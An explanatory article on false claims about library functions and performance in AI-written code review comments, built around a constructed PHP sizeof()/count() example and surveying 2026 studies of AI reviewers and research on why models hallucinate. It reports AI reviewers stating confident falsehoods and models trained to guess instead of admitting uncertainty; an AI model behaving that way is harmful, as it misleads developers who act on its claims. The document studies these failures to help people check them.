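# False claims about library functions and performance in language-model code review, and how to check them

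## What a false review comment looks like

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. The author submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that stays open for discussion until somebody merges it into the shared code. Reviewers work mainly from the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes, and attach comments to particular lines. Language models now write many of these comments, and some are false. A programmer who believes a false comment may spend hours on a problem that does not exist, or change working code for a bad reason.

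Here is a constructed example. A model reviews a change to a program in PHP, a language used mostly for websites, and leaves this comment:

> sizeof() is slower than count(); use count().

Both count() and sizeof() belong to PHP's standard library, the collection of ready-made functions that comes with the language. Each returns the number of elements in an array, which is PHP's word for a list or table of values. The PHP manual's *sizeof* page describes sizeof() as an alias of count(), meaning a second name for the same function, so there is no separate function that could be slower.

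Calling PHP's count function through its alias, sizeof, adds no extra step. PHP translates a program into simple instructions before running it, and in the PHP 8.4 compiler (Debian Sources' *zend_compile.c*), the same code handles both names. For an ordinary call with one argument, it produces the same instruction, ZEND_COUNT, under either name, plus a flag that records which name the programmer typed. Debian Sources' *basic_functions.stub.php*, which declares the standard functions, has the note "@alias count" directly above sizeof.

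The comment is still easy to accept because it is short and specific, it sounds like something an experienced PHP programmer would know, and following it doesn't break the code.

### Four kinds of claim

Typically, a program sends the model the diff and review instructions, then posts the model's comments on the pull request. Some set-ups also send other files from the project, or give the model tools to search the project or run code. If the model receives only the diff above, its input shows that the change calls sizeof() but contains no information about how fast sizeof() is, so anything it writes about that speed comes from its training.

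*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for catching ungrounded review comments, treats each comment as a set of claims and includes suggestions among them. It helps to use "claim" a little more strictly, for a single statement that is either true or false. For example, "sizeof() is slower than count()" is a claim, while "Use count()" is advice, whose value depends on the reasons behind it.

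Claims in review comments fall into four kinds, each with a different way to determine whether a claim is true. Software testers call such a method an oracle.

| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code claim | What the diff or the rest of the project contains | "Nothing else calls this function." | The diff, or a search of the project |
| Library claim | Whether a library function exists, what it accepts, what it does, or in which version | "is_integer() is deprecated." | The documentation or source code of the version in use |
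| Speed claim | Whether one piece of code takes more time or memory than another | "sizeof() is slower than count()." | A measurement, or source code that shows both doing the same work |
| Defect claim | Whether the code gives a wrong result or fails on some input | "This loop skips the last element." | A test that runs the code on that input |

A claim about speed can depend on a claim about the library. The comment on sizeof() makes a speed claim that assumes sizeof() and count() are different functions. Showing that they are the same function refutes the speed claim without any timing.

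The words "of the version in use" matter because a function can be deprecated in one version and not in another. A deprecated function still works, but the language's developers have marked it for likely removal, and calling it usually produces a notice. In PHP, is_integer() is an alias of is_int(), and the manual's *List of Function Aliases* describes the two names as equally good. PHP's developers have since voted 39 to 2, with three abstentions, to deprecate is_integer() in version 8.6, and the changelog in PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.6.0beta1* lists the deprecation as done. Version 8.6.0 came out on 19 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *PHP Release Notes* (2026). So the comment "is_integer() is deprecated" is false for a project on PHP 8.5 but becomes true when the project upgrades to 8.6. Someone who checked only the manual's list of aliases would get the wrong answer for 8.6, even though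 the list is official documentation.

### Preferences

Many review comments contain none of these kinds of claims. For example, "count() reads better than sizeof()" is a preference, which documentation or measurement can't settle.

There can be good reasons to prefer count() to sizeof(). In notes under the sizeof entry in the PHP manual, two programmers recommend count() because in C and related languages sizeof means the amount of memory something occupies, and readers who come from those languages may misunderstand the PHP name. In *Suggestion*, a request on PHP's bug tracker, Contento (2009) asked the developers to deprecate sizeof(), but the request is suspended. The manual's list of aliases gives a more practical reason, which is that when a function is renamed and its old name is kept for older programs, the old name may be removed some day. *Native Alias Functions Usage*, a rule in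 Exakat's PHP code checker, recommends count() on similar grounds, and its description adds that aliases do not improve performance.

None of these reasons is about speed, so a team could sensibly adopt count() everywhere and the constructed comment would still be false. Such comments survive partly because the advice is respectable, and a reviewer who agrees with it has little cause to look hard at the reason the model gave. But the false reason can also do damage. A programmer who believes it may replace every sizeof() in an old project to speed up a website, and the change will not make it faster.

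### Taking a longer comment apart

Real comments often mix several claims with a preference. Suppose that a pull request contains this diff, in which a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
-foreach ($items as $item) {
-    send($item);
+for ($i = 0; $i < sizeof($items); $i++) {
+    send($items[$i]);
 }
```

And suppose that a model comments as follows (this too is constructed):

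> This loop calls sizeof() on every pass. sizeof() is deprecated and slower than count(). If $items is null, the call throws a TypeError. Use count() instead, which also reads better.

The procedure is to write out each statement by itself, decide which kind it is, and go to its oracle.

1. "This loop calls sizeof() again on every pass." This is a code claim, and the diff settles it. The call sits in the loop's condition, which PHP evaluates before each pass. True.
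2. "sizeof() is deprecated." This is a library claim. sizeof() does not appear among the deprecations for PHP 8.6, nor among those that Scherzer, Andreev and colleagues (2026), in *Deprecations for PHP 8.7*, a draft dated August 2026, propose for the version after. False.
3. "sizeof() is slower than count()." This is the speed claim from before. False.
4. "If $items is null, the call throws a TypeError." This is a defect claim. The declaration of sizeof() in PHP 8.4 accepts only an array or an object of a type that PHP can count, so null, PHP's value for "nothing here", does stop the program with an error. True of the function. Whether null can ever reach this line is a further question, a code claim about the rest of the project.
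5. "count() reads better." A preference.

For deciding what to do, a comment is false if its advice depends on at least one false claim. This comment is false in that sense because, without its second and third statements, only the preference supports its advice to use count().

A programmer who dismissed the whole comment because of its false claim about deprecation would miss something useful in it. Given null, the old foreach loop would have issued a warning and continued, whereas the new loop halts the program. If null can occur there, the change has introduced a bug. Following the comment's advice would not fix it, because count() is the same function and fails on null in the same way.

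Another note under the manual's sizeof entry recommends storing the size of a huge array in a variable before the loop starts, because that is quicker than getting it on every pass. This speed claim is about how often the program makes the call, and it would be equally true or false with count() in place of sizeof(). A hurried reader could mistake it for a claim that the two functions differ in speed.

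### What "hallucination" means here

People often call false comments of this sort hallucinations. The word has several meanings, and they point to different checks.

Earlier research on generated text, as Tantithamthavorn and colleagues summarise it, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the model's input, from extrinsic ones, which the input does not support. In their own example, a change to a Java program replaces one way of fetching a user's record with another that doesn't make the program wait. The model's comment warns of SQL injection, an attack in which text supplied by a user runs as a database command, and recommends changes to how the program builds its query. The diff contains no query, so anyone can find the mistake by reading the comment beside the diff.

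That kind of reading doesn't reveal that the sizeof() comment is false. The change does call sizeof(), and the claim that it is slow contradicts a fact about PHP, not any line of the diff. Most false claims about libraries and speed are like this, because a diff shows calls to a library but almost never the library's code.

*HalluJudge* formally defines a claim as grounded only if the diff fully supports it, and a comment as a hallucination if it contains even one ungrounded claim. Taken literally, this definition correctly classifies "sizeof() is slower than count()" as a hallucination, but it also classifies the true statement "sizeof() is an alias of count()" as one, because the diff doesn't establish that either. The definition is suited to catching comments that have strayed from the change under review, but it can't separate true library claims from false ones. Tantithamthavorn and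 colleagues also write that hallucinated comments cannot be validated by compiling or running anything. That is true of a comment as a piece of prose, but it seems too pessimistic about the claims inside, since a short program can show what sizeof() does with null.

Some people also use "hallucination" more loosely, for any mistake a model makes. In a September 2025 entry in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Mike Caulfield's complaint that this usage had made the term nearly worthless. It used to mean material that a model had invented, such as a nonexistent method or library, which Willison describes as the usual form in programming. Caulfield would not apply it to a model that accurately repeats someone else's error. By his definition, the sizeof() comment may not be a hallucination if the model learned the claim from people who believed it. The comment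 is false either way, so the distinction doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to act on it.

### A true comment of the same shape

After the sizeof() example it is tempting to dismiss every comment that recommends one spelling over another for speed. That would be a mistake. Consider a comment on a program in Python:

> dict() is slower than {}; use {}.

Both expressions create an empty dictionary, Python's table of keys and values. The comment has the same form as the one about sizeof(), and it is true.

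Unlike sizeof() and count(), which lead to the same instruction, {} and dict() make Python do different amounts of work to create an empty dictionary. For {}, a single instruction, BUILD_MAP, creates the dictionary directly, according to the *dis* page of the Python documentation. For dict(), Python first has to find out what the name "dict" refers to, because any program can give that name another meaning. The LOAD_NAME instruction looks for it among the local names, then the global ones, then those built into the language. The CALL instruction then calls whatever LOAD_NAME found.

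Measurements also show that {} is faster. *dict() vs. {}*, a blog post that lists the instructions for both side by side, reports that on Python 3.11 dict() took 29.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and {} took 14.2. On Python 3.8, the times were 57.2 and 14.2. dict() therefore took about twice as long as {} on the newer version and four times as long on the older one, so a comment that gave either ratio without naming a version could not be fully checked. Pylint's *use-dict-literal / R1735*, a rule in a widely used checker for Python code, recommends {} for the same reason, that it avoids a function call.

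The comment may still not be worth acting on. The message *performance of {} versus dict()*, sent to Python-Dev, the mailing list of Python's developers, explains why dict() must be slower but also challenges the others on the list to produce a realistic program in which creating dictionaries is the bottleneck. The figures for Python 3.11 suggest that such programs are rare. The gap is 15.6 nanoseconds per dictionary, so a program would have to create about 64 million empty dictionaries before using dict() added one second to its running time.

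## How often AI review comments are wrong

In a large study of the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, developers rejected about a quarter of the comments they replied to as false positives, meaning warnings about problems that did not exist. Four other studies from 2026 use different methods, but none of the five counts library claims or speed claims separately, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely a comment like the one about sizeof() is to be false. They do include rough overall rates and a few examples of false claims from real projects.

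### Comments that drew a reply

CodeRabbit reviews pull requests on GitHub. Besides reading the diff, it copies the whole project, maps how the parts depend on one another, runs more than 25 other checking tools, and can search the web for a library's documentation.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit had left on specific lines of code in 239 public projects. They kept the 31,073 that a developer had replied to, because a reply shows what the developer thought. The researchers sorted 297 of these by hand and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to sort the rest. On the 297, the model's labels matched the researchers' with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

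| What the developer did | Comments | Share of the 31,073 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Raised it with a colleague | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as a false positive | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected it for reasons of design or taste | 7,345 | 23.6% |
| Rejected it as outside the purpose of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% |
| Rejected it as already dealt with | 822 | 2.6% |

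Developers rejected 17,500 comments, or 56.3%, and 43.3% of the rejected comments were false positives. Many of the others were true. For example, one developer rejected a request for error handling because the function belonged to a prototype. The error handling was missing, but the developer had left it out on purpose.

In a typical false positive, CodeRabbit warned that a program that loads data one page at a time would keep requesting pages forever, and marked the warning as critical. The developer replied that the program requests another page only when the server reports that there is one. The warning was wrong because of how the server behaves, which the diff did not show.

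### What the 24% leaves out

Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments drew a reply. Developers may fix the code without replying when they agree with a comment and ignore it when they disagree, so it's hard to say whether the comments with replies were better or worse than the rest. If every unanswered comment were right, the 7,570 false positives would be 2.3% of all the comments collected. The real rate could be anywhere between that and well above 24%.

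The labelling may also have inflated the number of rejections, because the instructions to GPT-5.1 made "rejected" the default label. A reply counted as acceptance only if the developer agreed or meant to act, and as discussion only if it called in another person. If a developer just asked CodeRabbit to explain its comment, GPT-5.1 had to label the reply a rejection and choose a reason for it.

GPT-5.1 was given the comment and the reply but not the code, so it could record that a developer thought a comment was false but could not check whether the developer was right. A true warning that a developer wrongly dismissed would count as a false positive, and a false comment that a developer believed would count as accepted. The comment on sizeof() could easily be one of these misclassified comments.

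The data also cover only September 2023 to September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Over those two years, the share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among rejected comments, the share that were invalid (false positives, redundant suggestions and suggestions outside the purpose of the change) fell by about 0.3 points a month. But false positives alone had no statistically significant trend, so the data don't show that CodeRabbit was steadily making fewer false claims.

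### Where library and speed claims would fall

Lin and colleagues also sorted the comments by subject. The closest category to library claims is "interface", which covers problems in how code interacts with other software or equipment, such as a library, a database or the operating system. Developers rejected 40.8% of the 1,230 comments in this category as invalid, compared with 32.7% of all comments. This suggests that CodeRabbit was less reliable about things outside the project, but the evidence is weak because the category mixes libraries with much else.

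A comment such as "use count()" would more likely fall under "solution approach", which covers suggestions to write the same thing another way. Developers rejected 24.6% of these suggestions as invalid and another 34.7% over design or taste.

The causes that the researchers assigned to false positives are less helpful here, because none of the four is a mistaken belief about a library. CodeRabbit had misread the code under review in 43.4% of cases, misunderstood the design of the system in 43.0%, missed something in another file in 10.3%, and overlooked how the project organises its work in 3.3%. In one of the misreadings, it warned that a function used two names that the file never imported, and the developer answered that the function was gone. Any false positive in which CodeRabbit misremembered what a library function does must have been counted under one of these four causes.

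### Predicting which comments developers will reject

If developers reject more than half of the comments they answer, catching the bad ones before anybody reads them would be useful. Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could predict a rejection from the comment alone, or from the comment and the diff.

They measured the predictions by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged comments that developers had rejected, and recall is the share of rejected comments that the model flagged. The F1 score combines the two into one number, which is high only if both are high.

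With prompting alone, GPT-5.1 never found more than 15% of the rejected comments. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, performed best after training on 30,776 labeled comments. Given both the comment and the diff, it reached 68% precision, 87% recall and an F1 score of 76%.

The trained model's F1 score is only four points higher than that of a useless filter that flags every comment, assuming developers rejected 56.3% of the test comments, the same share as in the whole collection. Such a filter would have 56.3% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of about 72%.

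In a set of 1,000 comments where developers rejected 563 and accepted or discussed 437, the trained filter would remove about 490 of the rejected comments. It would also remove about 230 of the accepted or discussed ones, which is more than half of the useful comments.

The filter also learns which comments developers reject, rather than which are false. The rejected comments include true ones that developers find unwelcome. If developers tend to accept a certain kind of false comment, the filter will learn to let it through.

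### Comments left unresolved

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 pull request review comments by the AI coding tools Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. Somebody in the project had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The gap between these rates and CodeRabbit's much worse 36.4% is weak evidence of which tool is right more often, because the two studies measure different things. These rates include comments that nobody answered, and on GitHub a person can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code.

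To see why some comments stayed unresolved, the researchers read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had replied. In 112 of them, the author had written the code that way deliberately. In 114, the author had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. The comment was incorrect in 67 (14%). The researchers classed 63 of these as "factually wrong or false positive" and four as hallucinations, meaning comments based on invented facts about the code.

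The definition of "factually wrong or false positive" includes misunderstandings of APIs, the functions that a library or service offers to other programs. The 63 may well include false claims about libraries, but Cynthia and colleagues do not count these separately, and the cases they quote are of other kinds. In PostHog, a tool for analysing how people use websites, an agent complained about the grammar of a message, and the developer pointed out that the message already used the singular correctly. In Ray, a system for running programs on many computers at once, an agent warned that a change had removed the Java setup steps and would break the build, but the developer said those steps had never existed.

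The example closest to a disputed speed claim also comes from Ray. An agent warned about caching in a change to a Dockerfile, a list of steps for packaging a program. Caching means keeping the result of a step for reuse, usually to save time. The developer asked if the agent was sure, and told it to look up where the project used the file and explain how caching could be turned on at all. The researchers classified this as a question about an agent's claim and do not report whether the warning was right.

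The exchange that gave the study its title shows how imprecise such labels can be. A developer on smolagents, a library for building AI agents, answered a Copilot comment with "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". The reply denies a factual claim, but the researchers class the comment as "dismissed as low-value", so it is not one of the 67 incorrect ones.

The study also gives a reason not to treat acceptance as proof that a comment is true. People acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, and on 64.6% of those that didn't. Of the characteristics the researchers tested, the presence of such code was the strongest predictor of whether people acted on a comment. Ready-made code makes a comment easier to follow whether or not its reasons are true, and replacing sizeof() with count() is a very easy edit.

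### When engineers judge every comment

Having engineers judge every comment avoids the problem of missing replies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AACR-Bench* while building a test for AI reviewers. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 2,145 comments on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. At least two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled their disagreements. They kept 1,114 comments, or 52%.

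The researchers do not break down the reasons for dropping the other 48%, so we can't tell how many were false. They report that models still make "knowledge errors" in review, but do not give a count. The individual cases they publish are more informative, partly because some of the engineers' verdicts appear to be mistaken.

The clearest false speed claim in any of the five studies is one that the engineers approved. It concerns FreeCAD, a program for designing three-dimensional objects, and this line of C++, which starts a loop over a list of libraries:

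```cpp
for (auto& entry : *externalLibraries) {
```

According to the comment, the loop wastes time by copying every entry and should use `const auto& entry` instead. But the line already has `auto& entry`, and in C++ the ampersand makes `entry` a second name for an item already in the list, not a copy. Adding `const` would stop the loop from changing the item through that name, but it wouldn't save any copying.

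As with the comment on sizeof(), the advice is reasonable but the reason given for it is false. The analysis that Zhang and colleagues print beside the example repeats the error. Their list of approved comments includes some written by a model and some written by human reviewers and condensed by a model, and they do not say which kind this one is.

Another verdict seems wrong in the opposite direction. Claude, working as an agent, reviewed a change to RAGFlow, a system for answering questions from documents. The change contained this line of Python:

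```python
if ty.lower().find("cha"):
```

The programmer apparently wanted to check whether a data type's name contains "cha", as "varchar" does. But Python's find() returns the position where the text starts, counting from 0, or -1 if the text is absent, and Python treats every number except 0 as true. The condition is therefore true for "varchar", where find() returns 3, and also for "integer", where it returns -1. It is false for "char", where find() returns 0.

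Claude's comment explained this correctly, but the benchmark marks it as incorrect. The printed analysis criticizes agents for raising suspected bugs without confirming them, and does not discuss find(). That criticism partly applies here. The comment's claims about the library are true, but it also suggested that the program was probably storing wrong values, which would need a test to confirm.

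A third case shows why claims about copying are hard to judge from a diff. In Rust, clone() copies a value, which can take time and memory. A model reviewing Hyperswitch, a payment system, called one such copy unnecessary, and the benchmark marks the comment as incorrect. Whether the copy is necessary depends on whether the program still needs the original afterwards, so the comment makes a claim about the lines that follow. A search step had given the model extra code from the project, but some of it was for Cybersource, a different payment service from the one in the change.

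The benchmark also scores models by the share of their comments that match its list of approved ones. When the models worked as agents, which can explore a project on their own, between 6% and 36% of their comments about performance matched. A true comment also fails to match if it is missing from the list, so these figures do not show that most of the performance comments were false. The list probably has many gaps, because 1,027 of its 1,505 comments each came from only one of the six models.

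### A version claim that two reviewers shared

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the review of instruction files, which tell AI agents how to behave in a project. The researchers gave three AI reviewers the full project for each change, but no web access. They describe three cases in which a reviewer was "confidently wrong". They verified these cases by hand and offer them as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur.

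In one case, OpenCode, an AI reviewer running a DeepSeek model, made a wrong claim about code when it praised the folder structure in an instruction file for Microsoft's Azure tools as correct. A human reviewer noticed that the file mentioned an old folder, services/, which did not exist. Another case is closer to a disagreement about plans. Codex recommended that an NVIDIA project keep support for Python 3.10, when the author had decided to concentrate on 3.12.

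The remaining case, about Java versions, is less simple than it looks. An instruction file gave Java 21 as the current long-term-support release, a version that its makers keep repairing for years. A human reviewer confirmed this. Codex and Claude Code, running models from different companies, both objected that the latest such release was Java 25 and told the author to update the file. Yang and colleagues call Java 25 an invention.

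But Java 25 is a real long-term-support release, which came out in September 2025. If the change dates from before then, as the human reviewer's answer suggests, the claim was false for the project then but true by the time the researchers ran the models. The comment that is_integer() is deprecated became true in the same way. Advice based on a newer release can still be wrong for an older project.

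Human reviewers also make mistakes, though they seem to have made few in this setting. Yang and colleagues checked 1,987 human comments on instruction files against the project, the web and what the author did next, and confirmed 25 (1.3%) as false positives. They do not report a matching figure for the AI reviewers, so the study doesn't show how much more often the models are wrong.

### What developers report

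Another approach is to ask the people who read the comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. This recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in models newer than those in the CodeRabbit study.

Of the developers who answered the question, 35% said they encountered inaccurate AI comments at least half the time. That is a share of developers, not of comments, and they were estimating from memory. A developer who sees twenty comments on a pull request may remember the experience as inaccurate because of one bad comment. The response rate was 9%, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

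Nevertheless, 78% of developers who had used AI for review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made the quality worse. Reviews can improve despite frequent AI errors if somebody catches them, and 89% of respondents said they had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant.

The survey did not cover how they checked or how often they were fooled. One developer the researchers interviewed described comments that made no sense, though "superficially it might make sense and people go ahead and change the code", and said the changes introduced new problems. Among respondents, 28% found AI feedback difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time.

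## Why models make these claims and why they go uncorrected

The studies of review comments do not explain why models make false claims about libraries or speed, such as "sizeof() is slower than count()". Research on language models in general, and on models that write code, suggests several causes, some with much better evidence than others.

### Scoring that favours a guess

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that both stages push models toward confident falsehoods.

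Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task by counting a statement as valid if it assigns the statement a probability above a certain cut-off, and as an error otherwise. They prove that the rate at which a model generates false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on this task. The proof applies to models whose probabilities match the training text reasonably well, which is what pretraining aims for. So where the text gives no way to tell true from false, such a model will produce falsehoods, even if the text contains no errors.

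Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model can only memorise birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Models are more likely to get a library fact wrong when it follows from no rule and rarely appears in the training text. For example, the version in which a rarely used function lost an argument may appear only once, in a changelog. Models seldom get a fact wrong when the training text repeats it many times, as it probably does with the fact that sizeof() is an alias of count().

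The mathematics is also weaker for speed claims. The lower limit on the error rate subtracts 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the formula subtracts about 0.005. A comparison of two functions has three answers (slower, faster, the same), two of them wrong, so the formula subtracts 1 and no longer sets a minimum error rate. This half of the theory explains an invented version number better than it explains the comment on sizeof().

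The other half of the explanation concerns post-training, which removes many errors but, according to Kalai and colleagues, leaves too many because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out that a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

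Tests could instead subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then scores an average of p − (1 − p)L points by answering, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies this to a model that is 40% or 80% likely to be right about, say, whether a function is deprecated.

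| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but subtracting a point for each error gives it a score of −51 per hundred questions, compared with −4 for the newer model.

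Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". One is SWE-bench, which grades a model's repairs to real software as pass or fail using the project's tests.

Vempala, one of the researchers, calls this research "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) then ran an experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed.

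The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A company that judged the safeguard by accuracy alone would have discarded it.

The incentive to guess is measurable. Whether it causes the false statements that models make today is harder to show, because that would require training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

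The argument also fits code review imperfectly, because a reviewer, unlike someone answering an exam question, can leave a line without comment. Some tests of AI reviewers also penalize unsupported comments. In AACR-Bench, for example, every comment missing from the approved list lowers a model's share of matches. Nobody seems to have measured whether these penalties are enough to offset habits that a general-purpose model picked up from other tests.

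### Functions the model hardly knows

A model's built-in knowledge of a library stops at the date of its newest training text. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models cope with later changes, using 270 changes to eight Python libraries, including NumPy and SciPy. The libraries' developers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, changed a function's name, arguments or result in 128, and added a new function in 97. All the changes came in versions released after December 2023, and the researchers chose 11 models whose training text was older than that.

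The researchers asked each model to write a short example that used the updated function. One prompt contained only a brief description of the change, and another added the function's documentation. A separate model judged whether the example at least attempted to follow the change. If it did, the researchers ran the example with the version of the library that introduced the change.

| | Description only | Description and documentation |
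|---|---|---|
| Examples that attempted to follow the change | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Of those, examples that ran without an error | 42.55% | 66.36% |

Multiplying the two figures in each column gives a rough overall success rate of 32% without the documentation and 62% with it. Missing knowledge therefore causes mistakes about libraries, and supplying it prevents many of them.

Giving models the documentation doesn't prevent all of these errors. When the researchers also told the models to reason through the documentation and check their own work, the share of examples that ran rose to about 74%. Even with those instructions, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's cubature() function, which calculates integrals, with a rule named "genz-malek", which doesn't exist. The correct name is "genz-malik".

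Changes to existing functions were the hardest. With documentation but no extra instructions, about 58% of those examples ran, compared with 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements of deprecated ones. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what the model has already learned. If so, a reviewer model may be least reliable about familiar functions that have recently changed.

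These percentages don't apply to a reviewer running on a model from late 2026, because the 11 models are old, most are small, and they were writing code rather than reviewing it. But newer models have the same basic problem, because libraries keep changing after training ends. A model trained before PHP's developers voted to deprecate is_integer() has no information about the vote unless it appears in the prompt or search results.

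A model can also make a false claim by relying on facts that are true of a different version. Ashik and colleagues cite GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark in which leading models succeeded on only 48% to 51% of tasks that required code for a particular version of a library. The two AI reviewers that told a project to replace Java 21 with Java 25 seem to have made this kind of mistake.

A company's private libraries are an extreme case, since a model may have seen nothing about them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 60 studies, lists private code among the open problems because a model with too little exposure to it is more likely to make things up.

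### Old advice about speed

Kalai and colleagues prove that models would make errors even if their training text were perfect. Real training text is full of mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues cite studies of this repetition that cover common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical errors planted in training data. It is therefore well established that models repeat false text in other subjects, and it is reasonable to expect them to repeat false programming advice too.

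Advice about speed goes out of date easily because a new version of a language can change how long an operation takes, while forum posts about the old version stay online. In one documented case, the claim that dict() is four times slower than {} was accurate for Python 3.8. A model that repeats it in a review of Python 3.11 code gives a false figure, although {} is still faster.

That case shows that advice can persist after the version it described is outdated, but it doesn't show a model repeating the advice. To trace a false review comment to a particular forum post, a researcher would need to search the model's training text, which companies rarely publish.

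The claim that sizeof() is slow could plausibly come from a note in the PHP manual that advises against calling it on every pass of a loop. A model may have left out the part about the loop, or it may have learned the claim from people who had already left it out.

Post-training reduces some repeated errors, including widespread misconceptions, but the people who do it have probably given far less attention to a minor false belief about a PHP alias.

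### Two names for one function

In most programs, two different names refer to two different functions. A model that has learned this pattern might treat count() and its alias sizeof() as separate functions, and then assume that one is faster. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the research described here tests models on aliases.

There is some evidence that a name alone can lead a model to invent something. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. One said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

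The study of changing libraries includes an example closer to programming. Ashik and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the documentation for unique_values(), a function recently added to NumPy. The model called the older unique() function instead and used "unique_values" as a variable name. The researchers think that similar names draw models back to the function they already know. The example shows only that names can mislead a model, because here the model ignored a real difference between two functions, whereas the comment on sizeof() invents one.

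A model that writes "sizeof() is slower" might still answer correctly if asked whether the two names are aliases. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist matched. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across eight set-ups using GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, between 2.5% and 37.2% of answers were wrong when the two names were the only choices. Many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly.

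One explanation is that a model can follow a common association instead of a less common fact. Training text links the theory of relativity to Einstein so often that a model may answer "Einstein" even when asked about a physicist who did *not* formulate it. The same happens with everyday decisions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

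The researchers also give a mathematical argument that the tempting answer becomes more likely the more often its association appears in the training text. The experimental results are more convincing than this theory, because the derivation assumes that the details of the prompt do not affect the relative likelihood of the two answers, and that effect is a large part of what needs explaining.

In code review, this would mean that a model could correctly say that sizeof() is an alias when asked, but still call it slow when reviewing a loop, because people so often complain about speed when they discuss function calls in loops. A researcher could easily test this by taking a list of aliases from several languages, asking a model which names refer to the same function, and then counting how often the same model claims a difference in speed while reviewing code that uses them.

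### A request to find problems

A typical review prompt asks the model to find problems. If the change has none, the right output is no comments, which can look like a failure to do the task. A prompt that also asks for an explanation and a fix implies even more strongly that something is wrong.

Advice such as "use count()" is an easy way to fill the gap because it applies to any PHP change that contains sizeof() and sounds useful. A preference alone makes a weak review comment, but a claim about speed gives it a reason.

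The training data for specialised review models may encourage the same habit. According to *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually build these datasets by collecting pull requests and pairing each code change with a comment that a reviewer left on it. Datasets built this way therefore contain no examples of a reviewer reading a change and finding nothing to say.

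Centellas-Claros and colleagues recommend letting models decline to comment or ask for more information, but they did not measure how many false comments this would prevent. It is plausible that asking a model to find faults leads it to make false claims about libraries, but this cause has the least direct evidence of those considered here.

### Why nothing exposes the mistake

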